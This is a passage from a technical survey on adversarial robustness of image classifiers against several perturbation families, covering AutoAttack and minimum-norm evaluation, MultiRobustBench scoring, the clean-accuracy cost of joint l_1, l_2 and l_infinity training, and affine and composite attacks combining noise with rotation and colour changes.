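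FAB finds small perturbations by treating the border between two classes as approximately flat and moving towards it. Square Attack changes random square areas of the image and keeps each change that lowers the correct class's lead. It uses the classifier's scores but not its gradients, so it is the only one of the four attacks that could work against a filter whose gradient is zero.

Testing a claim about several norms requires running the whole AutoAttack ensemble once per norm and recording which images the model still classifies correctly in each run. The final figure is the share of test images classified correctly in every run. AutoAttack has no rotation, warping or colour attacks, so each of those families needs a separate attack. AutoAttack's running time depends on the model. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, it needed fewer than 200 forward and backward passes per image for networks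 with almost no robustness, and 7,566 for one with 77.1% robust accuracy.

### Measuring distances instead of testing one radius

Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack evaluates a model at a single radius and doesn't show how close its result is to the worst case. They instead use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label. The sizes of these perturbations give the model's robust accuracy at every radius.

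Their pool has seven attack methods, including a minimum-norm version of APGD. For each model, they define the attack frontier as the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. They then build ensembles that come close to this frontier but need fewer passes. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack most improves the result per extra pass, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000.

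To score an ensemble, they plot robust accuracy against radius and compare areas. Let A be the area under the curve from the ensemble, A* the area under the frontier's curve, and A_0 the clean accuracy multiplied by the radius at which the frontier reaches zero. The score is

$$\text{AOI}=\frac{A_0-A}{A_0-A^*}$$

If A_0 is 0.80, A* is 0.30 and A is 0.31, the ensemble scores 0.49/0.50, or 98%. The score compares the ensemble only with this pool, so attacks outside it could still be stronger.

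They chose the ensembles on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. At 12,000 passes, the ensemble scored at least as high as AutoAttack on all 13 networks for l_1, 12 for l_2 and 10 for l_infinity. The differences were smaller at the standard radii, where the ensemble lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack for l_2 and 0.6 more for l_1, while AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more for l_infinity. AutoAttack's figures at the usual CIFAR-10 radii are therefore reliable.

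One CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, from Maini and colleagues, was trained on all three norms. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 41.3% for l_1, 58.9% for l_2 and 35.5% for l_infinity, so its union accuracy cannot exceed 35.5%. The weakest of the three jointly trained networks in the 2020 paper had 42.5% accuracy against l_infinity at an almost identical radius. Stronger attacks probably explain most of this drop, although the network tested with AutoAttack may not be one of those in the 2020 results.

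An l_2-trained ResNet-18 in the same pool did better in every norm, with 43.1%, 77.1% and 44.1%. Scionis and colleagues report no union accuracies, so it isn't certain that this network also does better on the union, but the upper limit on its union accuracy is 7.6 points higher. Training on three norms evidently does not guarantee more robustness in any of them than a good single-norm network has.

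The distances would make union accuracy easy to compute. If d_p(x) is the smallest successful perturbation found for image x in norm p, the image survives when every distance exceeds its radius:

$$U(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\epsilon_\infty)=\frac1N\sum_{x}\mathbb 1\big[d_1(x)>\epsilon_1,\ d_2(x)>\epsilon_2,\ d_\infty(x)>\epsilon_\infty\big]$$

An image whose smallest adversarial perturbations have l_1, l_2 and l_infinity distances of 14, 0.7 and 6/255 fails at the usual CIFAR-10 radii because 6/255 is less than 8/255. It survives if the l_infinity radius is 4/255, and no further attack is needed to tell. Union accuracies at different radii are otherwise impossible to compare, so being able to reuse the distances at new radii may be the most useful thing minimum-norm attacks offer for testing several norms.

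Rankings also depend on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l_2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. At the usual radius of 0.5, the network from Maini and colleagues scores 58.9%, compared with 71.1% for one l_infinity-trained network, but it scores higher at larger radii. Over the whole l_2 curve, the two networks' scores are almost equal.

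The pool has one serious gap for multi-norm testing, which is that every attack in it needs gradients. Scionis and colleagues say that it cannot faithfully test defences that hide them. Testing the MNIST networks of 2019 with such an ensemble might have repeated the original mistake. A tester who uses the pool should also run a gradient-free method, such as Square Attack or the Pointwise Attack.

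### Do l_1 attacks need large changes?

An l_1 limit lets the attacker concentrate the perturbation on a few values, and most explanations of why l_infinity training fails against l_1 attacks rely on this. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much l_1 attacks depend on this concentration. They kept the l_1 radius fixed and lowered a cap on the change to any single value from 1 (no restriction) to 2/255.

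Three attacks were tested on six ordinarily trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any value. The median combination kept 97%, while the largest change fell by 80% and the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many values. In half of the 12 CIFAR combinations, the cap was 8/255 or less, which puts the perturbations inside the usual l_infinity ball as well.

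The attack has to enforce the cap during its search. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Shirian and colleagues compared this with running an ordinary l_1 attack and clipping the result to 16/255 afterwards. With clipping, APGD had a success rate of 46.7% and FMN, a minimum-norm attack, had 3.8%. With the cap enforced during the search, both reached about 92%.

The attacks need a looser cap against robust networks. Against an MSD network, APGD and SLIDE both needed a cap of at least 64/255 to keep 95% of their success. Against two l_infinity-trained transformers, APGD needed the cap removed entirely. This makes sense because training on l_infinity attacks teaches a network to resist small changes to every value, so the attacker needs larger ones. An l_infinity test therefore cannot replace an l_1 test on a jointly trained network, even though the two attacks overlap a good deal on an ordinary one.

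These results need some caution. The l_1 radius for the MSD comparison was 4, a third of the usual 12, and the attacks succeeded on only 12% to 13% of the images even without a cap. On the ImageNet transformer, SLIDE kept all its success under a cap of 4/255, but this is little evidence of what the network can resist, because SLIDE succeeded on only 6.0% of images while APGD succeeded on 20.8%.

They also found that, on an ordinary ImageNet transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also a valid l_1 perturbation, so the uncapped attack's success rate was at least 15 percentage points below what was possible. More restarts can close part of such a gap. On a ResNet-50, five uncapped runs reached 92.4%, about the same as one run with a cap of 64/255. Adding a few capped runs to an l_1 test therefore takes little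 compute and can catch images that the standard attack misses.

### MultiRobustBench and the competitiveness ratio

Testing against several norms still leaves out most ways to change an image. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, covers more by testing 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. That makes 180 attacks per model and 2,880 evaluations in total.

Dai and colleagues describe each test with two knowledge sets: all the attacks that can occur at test time, and the attacks the defender knew about when building the model. In the full-knowledge setting, the sets are the same, as in nearly all work on unions of l_p balls. In the partial-knowledge setting, the defender knew about only some of the test attacks. In the no-knowledge setting, the sets do not overlap, as when a defender prepares for faint noise and the attacker pastes a visible patch onto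 the image.

If a model trained on all nine attack types and a model trained on l_2 alone get the same score, the second has shown more ability to handle attacks its designers did not plan for. Readers cannot see this difference in a table that omits the defender's knowledge set.

Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues score a model by its competitiveness ratio, the measure behind the elastic and StAdv scores given earlier:

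$$\text{CR}=100\times\frac{\text{robust accuracy of the model}}{\text{robust accuracy of the best specialist for that attack}}$$

A model with 40% accuracy against an attack where the best specialist gets 50% scores 80. A better specialist would lower every model's score.

The benchmark combines the ratios into an average score and a worst-case score. A model that scores 80 on l_infinity attacks, 88 on l_2 attacks and 10 on elastic distortion has an average score of 59 and a worst-case score of 10.

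A second measure, the stability constant, describes how much robustness changes when the attack strength changes. A network trained against l_2 perturbations of radius 0.50 should be almost as accurate at radius 0.51. If its accuracy fell 30 points between the two, it would be a poor choice for anyone unsure of the attacker's exact limit, even if its accuracy at 0.50 were high.

Dai and colleagues found that defences had improved in average robustness over the nine attack types, but in the worst case all 16 models did worse than random guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2026 rankings of Scionis and colleagues show a similar imbalance among the l_p norms alone. The network that ranks first of 20 over the whole l_infinity curve ranks 14th for l_1 and 16th for l_2.

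### Which number to report

Union accuracy is the right summary when the adversary can try every attack on each image. The worst-case score in MultiRobustBench is more lenient because it uses only the single attack that does the most damage over the whole test set. If two attacks each cause errors on a different 30% of the images, accuracy under the worst single attack is 70%, while union accuracy is 40%.

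An average is appropriate when nobody is choosing the most damaging attack and the defender knows roughly how often each kind occurs. Dai and colleagues handle this case by weighting each attack's error by its frequency. They also describe a stricter option, in which the defender sets a separate error limit for each attack and accepts only a model that meets all of them. This option suits a product with written requirements better than any single score does.

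One objection to using worst-case accuracy over 180 attacks is that the hardest attack determines it. A defence could improve by 20 points against the other 179 without changing its worst-case accuracy. If the strongest version of an attack leaves even a defence specialised for it with 8% accuracy, a result below random guessing reflects the choice of attack strength as much as the defences.

The competitiveness ratio partly solves this problem, because an attack that defeats every model no longer automatically makes the score low. For example, a model with 9% accuracy where the specialist has 12% scores 75. But ratios of small numbers are unreliable. On 1,000 images, accuracies of 9% and 12% each have a sampling error of about two percentage points, which alone could put the score anywhere from below 60 to above 100.

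Dropping an attack because it is hard to defend against would be worse than keeping it, since an attacker has every reason to prefer it. It is better to include an attack in the worst case if a person would still recognise the picture at that strength. A defender can then show progress by reporting worst-case accuracy separately at each strength level, so that one extreme setting does not hide improvements at the others.

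## What the defence costs in clean accuracy

An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 correctly classifies 94.4% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images. At the usual radii, none of the jointly trained ResNet-18s that Croce and Hein or Jiang and Singh tested averages more than 87% on these images. Replacing ordinary training with adversarial training against one family lowers clean accuracy. Adding more families may lower it further, and usually lowers robust accuracy against the original family too.

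### Three losses on one network

Croce and Hein trained the same ResNet-18 from random weights with each single norm and each joint scheme, so the losses in clean accuracy are easy to compare. The figures are percentages and, except for the ordinary network, are averages over three runs.

| Training | Clean | l_infinity | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l_infinity only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
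| l_2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| l_1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 42.4 |

Switching from ordinary to single-norm training lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points for l_2, 8.5 for l_1 and 10.4 for l_infinity. Adding the other norms to l_infinity training lowers it by up to 3.6 points more with MAX, but raises it slightly with AVG. Every joint scheme has clean accuracy at least 4.3 points below that of the l_2 network.

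The pattern reverses for l_infinity robustness. MAX retains 45.7% accuracy under l_infinity attack, down from 48.1%, while SAT and AVG retain less than 41%. Since l_infinity is the hardest norm here, union accuracy closely follows l_infinity accuracy.

Switching from AVG to MAX raises union accuracy by 3.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points. On 10,000 test images, about 390 more would withstand every attack, and about 420 more would be misclassified without any attack. Both differences are well above the variation between runs, which was under one point for these two schemes. The differences in clean accuracy between MAX, MSD and E-AT are less certain, because E-AT alone varied by 1.4 points.

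The sum of clean and union accuracy is nearly constant, at 124.3 to 125.0 for all five schemes. Croce and Hein also fine-tuned l_infinity, l_2 and l_1 networks for three epochs with each scheme, and the sum stays between 123.3 and 125.2 in all 15 cases. The results range from 86.9% clean and 36.8% union accuracy for AVG on the l_2 network to 82.2% and 42.6% for MSD on the l_infinity network. RAMP, fine-tuned for three epochs by Jiang and Singh, has a sum in the same range, with 81.5% and 42.9%. For this network, choosing a scheme mostly means choosing how much clean accuracy to give up for union accuracy, at about one point for each point gained.

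Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the inputs and always finds the best family, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{union accuracy}$$

By this measure, MAX beats AVG only if q exceeds 4.2/(4.2 + 3.9), or about 52%. AVG beats the ordinary network once q exceeds about 20%. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the thresholds fall to about 10% and 2%. A defender who expects few attacks has little reason to choose MAX if errors under attack do no more harm than ordinary ones.

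### Why worst-case schemes cost more

Jiang and Singh attribute the drop in clean accuracy to a shift in the training data. Perturbed images follow a different distribution from clean ones, and a network becomes less accurate on clean images as it adapts to perturbed ones. MAX and MSD search for the perturbation with the highest loss on each image, so they shift the training data furthest.

AVG weakens this effect. Suppose the l_infinity, l_1 and l_2 copies of an image have losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9. MAX trains only on the l_infinity copy, while AVG trains on all three, with a mean loss of 1.37. The two milder copies are more useful for learning to classify clean images, but they protect the network less against the worst attack.

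SAT and E-AT, which use one attack per batch, show the same effect. E-AT replaces SAT's l_2 batches with harder ones. Its clean accuracy is 2.0 points lower than SAT's, and its union accuracy is 2.0 points higher.

MAX training lowers clean accuracy partly because it selects l_infinity attacks most often, and l_infinity training lowers clean accuracy the most. But the MAX network's clean accuracy is still 3.6 points below that of the network trained only on l_infinity, so training on the worst of three attacks for each image evidently lowers clean accuracy more than training on any one of them.

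### The price on other datasets and networks

The one-for-one exchange does not hold on MNIST. Croce and Hein tested five joint schemes there with the full AutoAttack, using the original AVG, MAX and MSD networks of Maini and colleagues. Clean accuracy ranged only from 98.2% to 99.1%, while union accuracy ranged from 20.3% to 53.9%. The MAX and SAT networks had the same clean accuracy, 98.6%, and were at opposite ends of the union range. Here the quality of the training matters far more than any sacrifice of clean accuracy. (The three older networks scored 10 to 22 points lower than in the 2020 tests, which used weaker attacks.)

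On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 to 8.1 points. The drop was smallest for the l_2-trained ResNet-50 (58.7% to 56.7%) and largest for the 2021 l_infinity-trained ResNet-50 (68.2% to 60.1%). Croce and Hein also fine-tuned several of the networks on a single new norm, which helps identify the source of the loss. The following clean accuracies, in percent, are for three networks that started with l_infinity training.

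| Network | Before | l_2 only | l_1 only | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.9 | 62.9 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 | 66.5 | 61.0 | 62.6 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 | 71.5 | 65.8 | 68.0 |

Adding l_2 robustness barely lowers clean accuracy, and training only on l_1, the hardest norm on ImageNet, lowers it more than training on l_1 and l_infinity together. The number of families therefore seems to matter less than how much of the training goes to the hardest one. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning the l_1-trained ResNet-18 on l_infinity attacks alone reduced its clean accuracy from 87.1% to 82.7%, while E-AT reduced it to 83.6%.

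The WideResNet-70-16 with extra training images has almost no further loss of clean accuracy. It had 90.7% before fine-tuning and 90.6% after RAMP. Its accuracy against l_infinity attacks fell from 65.6% to 54.7%, though, so nearly the whole price is in the original family. (The two figures come from different test samples, so the difference could be off by a few points.)

### The price at larger radii

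Jiang and Singh retrained a ResNet-18 at several l_infinity radii, keeping the l_1 radius at 12. The table gives clean and union accuracy in percent.

| l_infinity radius | E-AT clean | E-AT union | RAMP clean | RAMP union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 87.2 | 55.4 | 86.3 | 59.1 |
| 4/255 | 86.8 | 53.7 | 86.1 | 57.4 |
| 8/255 | 82.8 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 44.5 |
| 12/255 | 77.5 | 28.7 | 73.7 | 33.3 |
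| 16/255 | 69.4 | 18.7 | 65.0 | 25.0 |

(The 8/255 row comes from a test with an l_2 radius of 0.25 instead of 0.5, but l_2 attacks did not limit union accuracy there.)

Clean accuracy hardly changes as the l_∞ radius rises from 2/255 to 4/255, but with E-AT it then falls by more than 17 points by 16/255. Choosing RAMP over E-AT also lowers clean accuracy more at larger radii. At 4/255, RAMP's union accuracy is 3.7 points higher than E-AT's and its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower. At 12/255, the differences are 4.6 and 3.8 points. The l_1 radius matters less, as raising it from 6 to 18 lowered E-AT's clean accuracy only from 85.5% to 81.0%.

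Defending against a large l_2 radius can lower clean accuracy just as much. At the radius of 1.5 discussed earlier, E-AT lacks the l_2 training it needs. Using MAX instead lowers clean accuracy from 83.5% to 74.6% and raises union accuracy by 10.1 points, again close to a one-for-one trade.

Training at a larger radius than the test requires lowers clean accuracy much more than it raises robust accuracy, at least for l_infinity alone. ReBAT is a method for improving the balance between the two. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that when ReBAT used a stronger attack (with a radius such as 10/255) later in training, clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.2 points.

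### Whether the loss is inherent

Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to lower clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argued that it can, because some features are useful on clean images but easy for an attack to reverse. In their artificial problem, with the earlier values of 10,000 weak features, α = 2 and p_0 = 0.977, the best classifier for clean inputs combines the strong feature with the weak ones. It is about 99.5% accurate on clean inputs, but an l_infinity attack of radius 0.04 reduces that to about 14%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 97.7% accurate with or without the attack. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points in this problem, and more training data would not recover them.

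Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that in the standard datasets of real images, images from different classes are several times further apart than the attacks can move them, so their perturbed versions never coincide. Some classifier must therefore be both accurate and robust on those images, and the loss of accuracy comes from training methods that fail to find it.

The same argument extends to two families. An l_infinity change to image x and an l_1 change to image x′ cannot produce the same picture if

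$$\sum_i\max\big(|x_i-x'_i|-\epsilon_\infty,\ 0\big)>\epsilon_1$$

Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.1 at every value have an l_1 distance of about 307, far above the l_1 radius of 12. On this view, joint training does not inherently reduce clean accuracy either.

But separation within a finite set of images is weaker evidence than it appears. Inputs drawn from the artificial problem are also far apart, yet Theorem 1 rules out a classifier that resists both families on new inputs from that problem.

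Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) attributed the loss of clean accuracy to small training sets. They studied regression problems in which the true function is both accurate and robust. Fitting a few examples together with perturbed copies can still move the fitted function further from the true one elsewhere, which raises error on clean inputs. The effect disappears with enough data, and unlabelled examples can make up for much of the shortage.

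Defending against several families may reduce clean accuracy because features conflict or because training samples are scarce. Training on more data should distinguish these explanations, as it should for the gap between joint and separate models. The loss should shrink with more data if samples are scarce, but some should remain however large the training set becomes if features conflict. In that case, each new family may also make more features unreliable.

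Even when features conflict, defending against another family does not always lower clean accuracy. At the radii of Theorem 11, Tramèr and Boneh's classifier for both families has about 99.3% clean accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the classifier that uses only the strong feature. The classifier for both families has to use both kinds of feature to resist both attacks, and this also helps on clean inputs.

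The evidence on clean accuracy favours the explanation that training sets are too small. Jiang and Singh trained a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch with RAMP on the standard training set and got 81.1% clean and 44.6% union accuracy. A 2019 network of the same architecture, trained with extra images and then fine-tuned with RAMP, also on extra images, reached 89.2% and 52.7%, both 8.1 points higher. The two networks also differed in how they were trained, but both accuracies could not have risen if there were a fixed trade-off between them.

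The gap between joint and specialised models looks less encouraging. Separate WideResNet-70-16 networks have 65.6% accuracy against l_infinity, 81.7% against l_2 and 70.2% against l_1, so a joint model could reach 65.6% union accuracy if the families did not conflict. RAMP's best result is 53.3%, which is 12.3 points lower. For the ResNet-18, fine-tuned for the same three epochs, the gap is 5.2 points (48.1% to 42.9%). The gap was wider with more data and a larger network, as one would expect if the families conflict. Three epochs may also be too few for the larger network, so a full joint training run at that size would be a better test.

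### Which remedies work on the union

Much recent work on clean accuracy tests only one norm. The table compares networks before and after each change, with the measure of robustness in the last column.

| Change | Clean | Robust accuracy | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra images, WideResNet-28-10 with RAMP | 81.1 to 89.2 | 44.6 to 52.7 | Union |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, both with extra images | 89.4 to 90.6 | 52.9 to 53.3 | Union |
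| E-AT fine-tuning for 15 epochs instead of 3, ResNet-18 | 82.3 to 84.6 | 41.2 to 43.2 | Union |
| Weight-correlation penalty added to RAMP, ResNet-18 | 86.3 to 87.1 | 59.1 to 59.9 | Union, at 2/255 |
| Projected ordinary updates, ResNet-18 | 84.2 to 84.5 | 47.4 to 48.3 | l_infinity |
| A 2025 trade-off method, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1 to 90.9 | 46.3 to 50.8 | l_infinity |

Extra training images have the largest measured effect on accuracy against the union of perturbation families. Madaan and colleagues' semi-supervised experiment is consistent with this. But these results come from real images. Croce and Hein excluded starting networks trained on synthetic data, and Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the same CIFAR-10 networks. Generated images work well when the defence targets only l_infinity perturbations. *S2O* lists a WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million generated images at 88.6% clean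 and 61.0% robust accuracy, and a slightly larger network trained without them at 84.7% and 53.0%.

Closing the remaining gap with more generated data would take far more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, reports that the CIFAR-10 record holder reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted to such networks levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. These predictions are for robust accuracy against a single family of perturbations, and training against several families jointly would probably take more.

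Once a network trains on extra images, making it larger helps much less than adding those images did. Moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 1.2 points of clean accuracy and 0.4 points of union accuracy, but each epoch of RAMP took about five times as long (7,258 seconds instead of 1,456).

Longer fine-tuning needs the least compute of the remedies in the table. The 12 additional epochs took about half an hour on one graphics card and improved both clean and union accuracy by at least two points. The resulting ResNet-18 has higher clean accuracy than the l_infinity network it started from (84.6% against 83.7%). With RAMP, 15 epochs gave 83.0% clean and 44.9% union accuracy. In both cases, the two accuracies add up to about three points more than the usual 125, without any new training images, so some of the accuracy that joint training seems to lose is lost because training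 stops too early. E-AT reduced the clean accuracy of an ordinary starting network from 94.4% to 66.6% in three epochs, and after 15 it had recovered only to 76.0%.

RAMP's projected updates have little effect on clean accuracy when Jiang and Singh test them alone against l_infinity attacks. Training first on clean images for 40 epochs raised clean accuracy a little further, to 84.9%. The evidence for training against the union of attacks is indirect. Trained from scratch with these updates, RAMP has 82.1% clean accuracy, compared with 80.4% for MAX, and both have 44.0% union accuracy. After three epochs of fine-tuning without the updates, RAMP has slightly lower clean accuracy than MAX. This suggests that the projection helps clean accuracy in joint training, though differences in setup or RAMP's other loss term could also explain some of the gain.

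The weight-correlation penalty of *S2O* raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points at one set of radii and 0.5 at another, which may be due to chance. The last row of the table shows a larger gain from a 2025 method by Waseda and Echizen that *S2O* uses as a baseline. On CIFAR-100, this method raised clean accuracy from 59.8% to 72.5% with no loss of l_infinity robustness. A gain this large makes the method well worth testing on several norms.

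*Generalist++* (2025) compares its method for reducing the trade-off with MSD, E-AT and RAMP, but it defines union robustness as the average of l_infinity and l_2 accuracy. That average leaves out l_1 and can be well above the true union accuracy.

### Mixing a clean and a robust model

A defender can also keep an accurate ordinary network and average its class probabilities with those of a robust one. Let a be the weight on the robust network, and let m be its margin, meaning the probability it gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other. The worst an attacker can do to the ordinary network is to make it completely certain of a wrong class. The mixture still answers correctly if

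$$a\,m-(1-a)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m>\frac{1-a}{a}$$

With a = 0.8, the robust network needs a margin above 0.25 under attack. If the robust network narrowly prefers a wrong class on a clean image, with a margin of −0.10, an ordinary network with a margin of 0.95 corrects the mistake, because the combined margin is 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.11.

The condition does not depend on the norm, so the method could work for a union of families. The loss would come from images on which the robust network is right by a margin of less than 0.25 under some attack. Adversarially trained networks often have small margins, and a jointly trained network has to keep them large in every norm. Published tests of such mixtures have mostly used one norm, so the size of this loss is unknown.

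*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) tests a related idea on the true union of l_1, l_2 and l_infinity. It combines several robust networks, called experts, and a router determines how to use them for each image. On CIFAR-100, it reports 18.2% union accuracy, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and higher clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, it reports 73.6% clean accuracy and 39.7% union accuracy, compared with 35.8% union accuracy for MSD. If these gains hold against attacks that target the router and the experts together, combining models can improve both clean and union accuracy.

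## Attacks left out of training: combined and unseen perturbations

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker uses only one family on each image. A real attacker could also rotate an image slightly and then add noise to it, or make a kind of change not included in training.

### Blending two families

Tramèr and Boneh studied an attacker who divides one allowance between two families, which they call an affine attack. The attacker chooses a weight β between 0 and 1 and adds a perturbation from the first family, at β times its full size, to one from the second, at 1 − β times its full size:

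$$S_{\text{affine}}=\{\,r_1+r_2:\ r_1\in\beta S_1,\ r_2\in(1-\beta)S_2,\ 0\le\beta\le 1\,\}$$

Suppose the first family is rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels, and the second is l_infinity noise. With β = 1/3, the attacker may rotate by up to 10 degrees, shift by up to one pixel and use up to two-thirds of the noise radius. Setting β to 1 allows only rotations and shifts, and setting it to 0 allows only noise, so the affine attacker is at least as strong as one who chooses a single family for each image.

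For a linear classifier with weights w and two l_p norms, blending gains nothing. Full l_infinity and l_1 attacks lower the score by ε_∞‖w‖_1 and ε_1‖w‖_∞, and the blend lowers it by

$$\beta\,\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1+(1-\beta)\,\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$$

This is a weighted average of the two, so it never exceeds the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to classifiers that are linear within both balls around each image.

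Their artificial problem shows that a curved decision boundary can make the blended attack stronger. With an l_infinity radius of 0.03 and an l_1 radius of 3, one non-linear classifier withstands either family alone on about 67% of inputs. For an input labelled +1, a blending attacker can use two-thirds of the l_1 allowance to reverse the strong feature and a third of the l_infinity allowance to lower the weak features' mean from 0.02 to 0.01. For an input labelled −1, the attacker uses only l_infinity noise, raising that mean from −0.02 to 0.01. The attacked inputs from the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can get more than half of them right.

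Blending l_infinity noise with rotation and translation helps the attacker even against a linear classifier. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for their grid version of the problem, in which a spatial attack swaps the strong feature with one of N others. The proof assumes that N is greater than 2 and that the classifier gives every feature a positive weight, with the largest on the strong feature.

Blending noise with a spatial attack does more damage than either alone because the damage from noise grows in proportion to its radius, while the damage from a spatial attack grows quickly at first and then levels off. The lowest weak feature is about −2.2 on average with 49 positions to choose from, and still about −1.9 with 24. If the strong feature is 1, a swap opens a gap of 3.2 with 49 positions and 2.9 with 24. Half the spatial allowance therefore does about 90% of the damage, and the attacker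 can use the other half for noise. If each full attack would lower the score by 1, an even blend lowers it by about 1.4.

Tramèr and Boneh tested affine attacks on the networks they had trained with MAX. To combine noise with rotation, they picked random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, ran an l_infinity attack on each transformed image and kept the most damaging result. To combine l_infinity with l_1, they alternated between updating the two perturbations. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images.

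| Dataset | Families | Union | Affine attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity and rotation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | l_infinity and l_1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| MNIST | l_infinity and rotation | 83.8 | 62.6 |

The drops with rotation are 9.7 and 21.2 points, far too large to be due to chance. Tramèr and Boneh treat the 3.1-point drop for l_infinity with l_1 as no real gain for the attacker, which fits their result for locally linear models. That drop could come partly from the extra attempts at each image, but a small real effect is also possible. Tramèr and Boneh left out the three l_p norms on MNIST because gradient masking would have made the result meaningless.

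### Choosing the order of several changes

In an affine attack, the two changes share one allowance. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker apply several changes in turn, each up to its own limit. Its composite adversarial attack uses l_infinity noise and five transformations of the whole image: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation.

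The order of the perturbations affects the result, and pixel values are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For example, a brightness increase of 0.2 and a contrast factor of 0.8 can be applied to a pixel value of 0.9 in either order. If the brightness change comes first, the value rises to 1.1, is clipped to 1 and ends at 0.80. If the contrast change comes first, the value falls to 0.72 and ends at 0.92.

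Six operations have 720 possible orders, too many to try on every image. The attack therefore learns the order along with the strength of each operation:

1. Start with a square table Z in which entry z_ij is the weight of operation j at position i. Every row and every column adds up to 1.
2. Build a surrogate image by applying, at each position, a mixture of all the operations with those weights.
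3. Compute how the loss on the surrogate image changes with each weight, and raise the weights that increase it.
4. Rescale the rows and columns in turn, 20 times, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Turn the table into one definite order with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning each operation to exactly one position.

The attack needs the surrogate image because testing the operations in one order gives no information about the other orders. If the first row of a two-operation table is (0.7, 0.3), the first surrogate is 70% of the image after operation 1 plus 30% of the image after operation 2, so its loss depends on both weights. The attack tunes each operation's strength, such as the rotation angle, with a form of PGD that steps along the sign of the gradient and clips the result to the allowed interval.

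Compared with a random order, the learned order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet. Hsiung and colleagues then trained models on these attacks, a method they call generalised adversarial training (GAT). They report that the robust accuracy of GAT models exceeds that of other adversarially trained models by 30% to 60% on average against the five transformations, and by 15% to 22% when l_infinity noise is included.

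The same group maintains a public ranking, described in *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022). It gives accuracy under AutoAttack, under the five transformations ("semantic") and under all six operations ("full"). These were its top three entries on each dataset in 2022, with accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Semantic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
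| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | GAT | 85.4 | 41.9 | 70.3 | 21.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | l_infinity, generated images | 85.6 | 56.9 | 22.2 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | l_infinity, generated images | 88.7 | 66.1 | 17.4 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | GAT | 60.0 | 20.9 | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | l_infinity | 62.4 | 28.9 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | l_infinity | 68.4 | 38.1 | 9.8 | 1.3 |

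The two ImageNet ResNet-50s give the fairest comparison. GAT is 27.3 points more accurate than the other model against the five transformations and 8.5 points more accurate against all six operations, but 8.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack and 2.5 points less accurate on clean images. It still misclassifies nearly nine in ten images when the attack uses all six operations.

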